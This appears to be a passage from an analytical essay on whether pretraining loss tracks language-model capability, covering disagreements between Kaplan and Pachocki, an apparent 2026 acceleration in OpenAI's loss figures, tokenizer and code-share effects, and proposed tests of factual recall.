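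Kaplan accepts that loss is an excellent research tool and that it can forecast how strong a model will be at the end of pre-training. But he objects that it gives "a lower bound on model capabilities but not an upper bound". A base model with low loss has some minimum ability, and reinforcement learning can add a great deal that the loss will never reflect. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) also reports his objection that a developer can change the loss by changing how it arranges training or formats the test.

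*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives an extreme example of how loss can make a base model look much worse than it is. A model that never produces the letter Z gives zero probability to every token that contains one. Because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity, a single Z in the test text makes the loss infinite, although the model could still be extremely capable. The "lower bound" also needs qualifying, because a base model with low loss may score badly until post-training teaches it to answer in the required form.

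Pachocki and Kaplan disagree more about emphasis than about the facts. Pachocki himself says that loss does not capture progress outside pre-training. The higher score of o3 at the same loss could come from eliciting existing abilities or from creating new ones, and only OpenAI can sample its base models to find out which.

Both would also expect a better base model to help. Larsen and colleagues say it's unclear to what extent further progress in post-training depends on better pre-training. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型*, by the Chinese technology site 机器之心 (2026), reports that an internal Anthropic model from November 2026 had a much lower loss than earlier ones and scored well above Claude Fable 5.2, the company's strongest released model, on its index. A lower loss can therefore come with a higher index score, though it doesn't always.

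### The faster fall in 2026

*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) examines OpenAI's figures for METR, a non-profit that measures AI capabilities. It fits two straight lines to the losses, with a break in February 2026, and leaves out OpenAI's unreleased internal model. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year before the break and about 0.156 a year after it, or 7.1 times as fast. A fall as large as the difference between o3 and GPT-4.5 would have taken 14 months at the old rate and takes two months at the new one.

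Mowshowitz notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, had similar losses, and concludes that OpenAI's progress in that period came almost entirely from post-training and the move to reasoning. The two models score 126 and 153 on Epoch's index. Loss falls quickly from GPT-5.3 onward, so pre-training could explain much more of the gap between a model from 2025 and one from late 2026.

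I think Mowshowitz's conclusion about the earlier period is roughly right for benchmark scores, but it probably understates OpenAI's pre-training progress. OpenAI has not disclosed the sizes of these models. If GPT-5.2's base model is much smaller than GPT-4's, then reaching the same loss was a real improvement, and a smaller model takes less compute to train with reinforcement learning. OpenAI also changed its tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. If the new tokenizer splits code into fewer tokens and OpenAI's figures don't correct for this, the figures make the later models look worse than they are. The change came before all four OpenAI models in the table, so it should not affect those comparisons.

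The sharp bend is less certain than the two slopes suggest. Mowshowitz reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects a measurement artefact. Mowshowitz doubts this but acknowledges that OpenAI's held-out text set is small. Even if the bend is real, a sevenfold change in the rate at which loss falls need not mean a sevenfold change in how fast ability grows. The essay *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* compares loss to reaction time, which is related to human intelligence but not linearly, and raises much the same problem about equal steps on Epoch's index.

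Even if the acceleration is real, more web text may not be the cause, because loss also falls when a developer uses a larger model, a better architecture, cleaner text or a mixture closer to the test. Anthropic's computing figures don't settle the question. Its chief architect, Sam McCandlish, disclosed that most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. By the usual estimate, 10²⁶ operations would be enough to train a model with a trillion parameters on 17 trillion tokens, or one with 200 billion parameters on 83 trillion tokens. Kaplan says that better algorithms have contributed more to recent progress than additional computing, which is some reason to doubt that the volume of text is the main cause.

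### Code and factual recall

OpenAI measures loss on text from its own codebase. This suits a company that wants text its models have not seen and a way to track progress in programming, but it is a poor basis for conclusions about knowledge of history or medicine. Raschka expects some future gains in pre-training to come from working out how much code to include. A developer who raised that share could lower its loss on this test while its models learned fewer facts from web pages. The regression by Liu and colleagues similarly linked more code to lower scores on several language tests.

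The disclosures bear only indirectly on the gaps that developers most often attribute to web text. GPT-4.5 and o3 would make a good test, because loss and the index rank them in opposite orders. If factual recall follows loss, GPT-4.5 should beat o3 on SimpleQA, and o3 should do only slightly better than GPT-4o. Reasoning also helped Qwen 3 32B on PopQA, so a small lead for o3 over GPT-4o would not be surprising. If recall follows the index, o3 should win by a wide margin and GPT-4o should come last. Testers would need to turn off web search and count declined answers separately from wrong ones.

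A more direct measure would be each base model's loss on the answers. A laboratory could give its base models sentences such as "The capital of Burkina Faso is Ouagadougou" and average the loss over only the answer tokens, separately for common and rare facts. Neither post-training nor skill at predicting code would affect the result.
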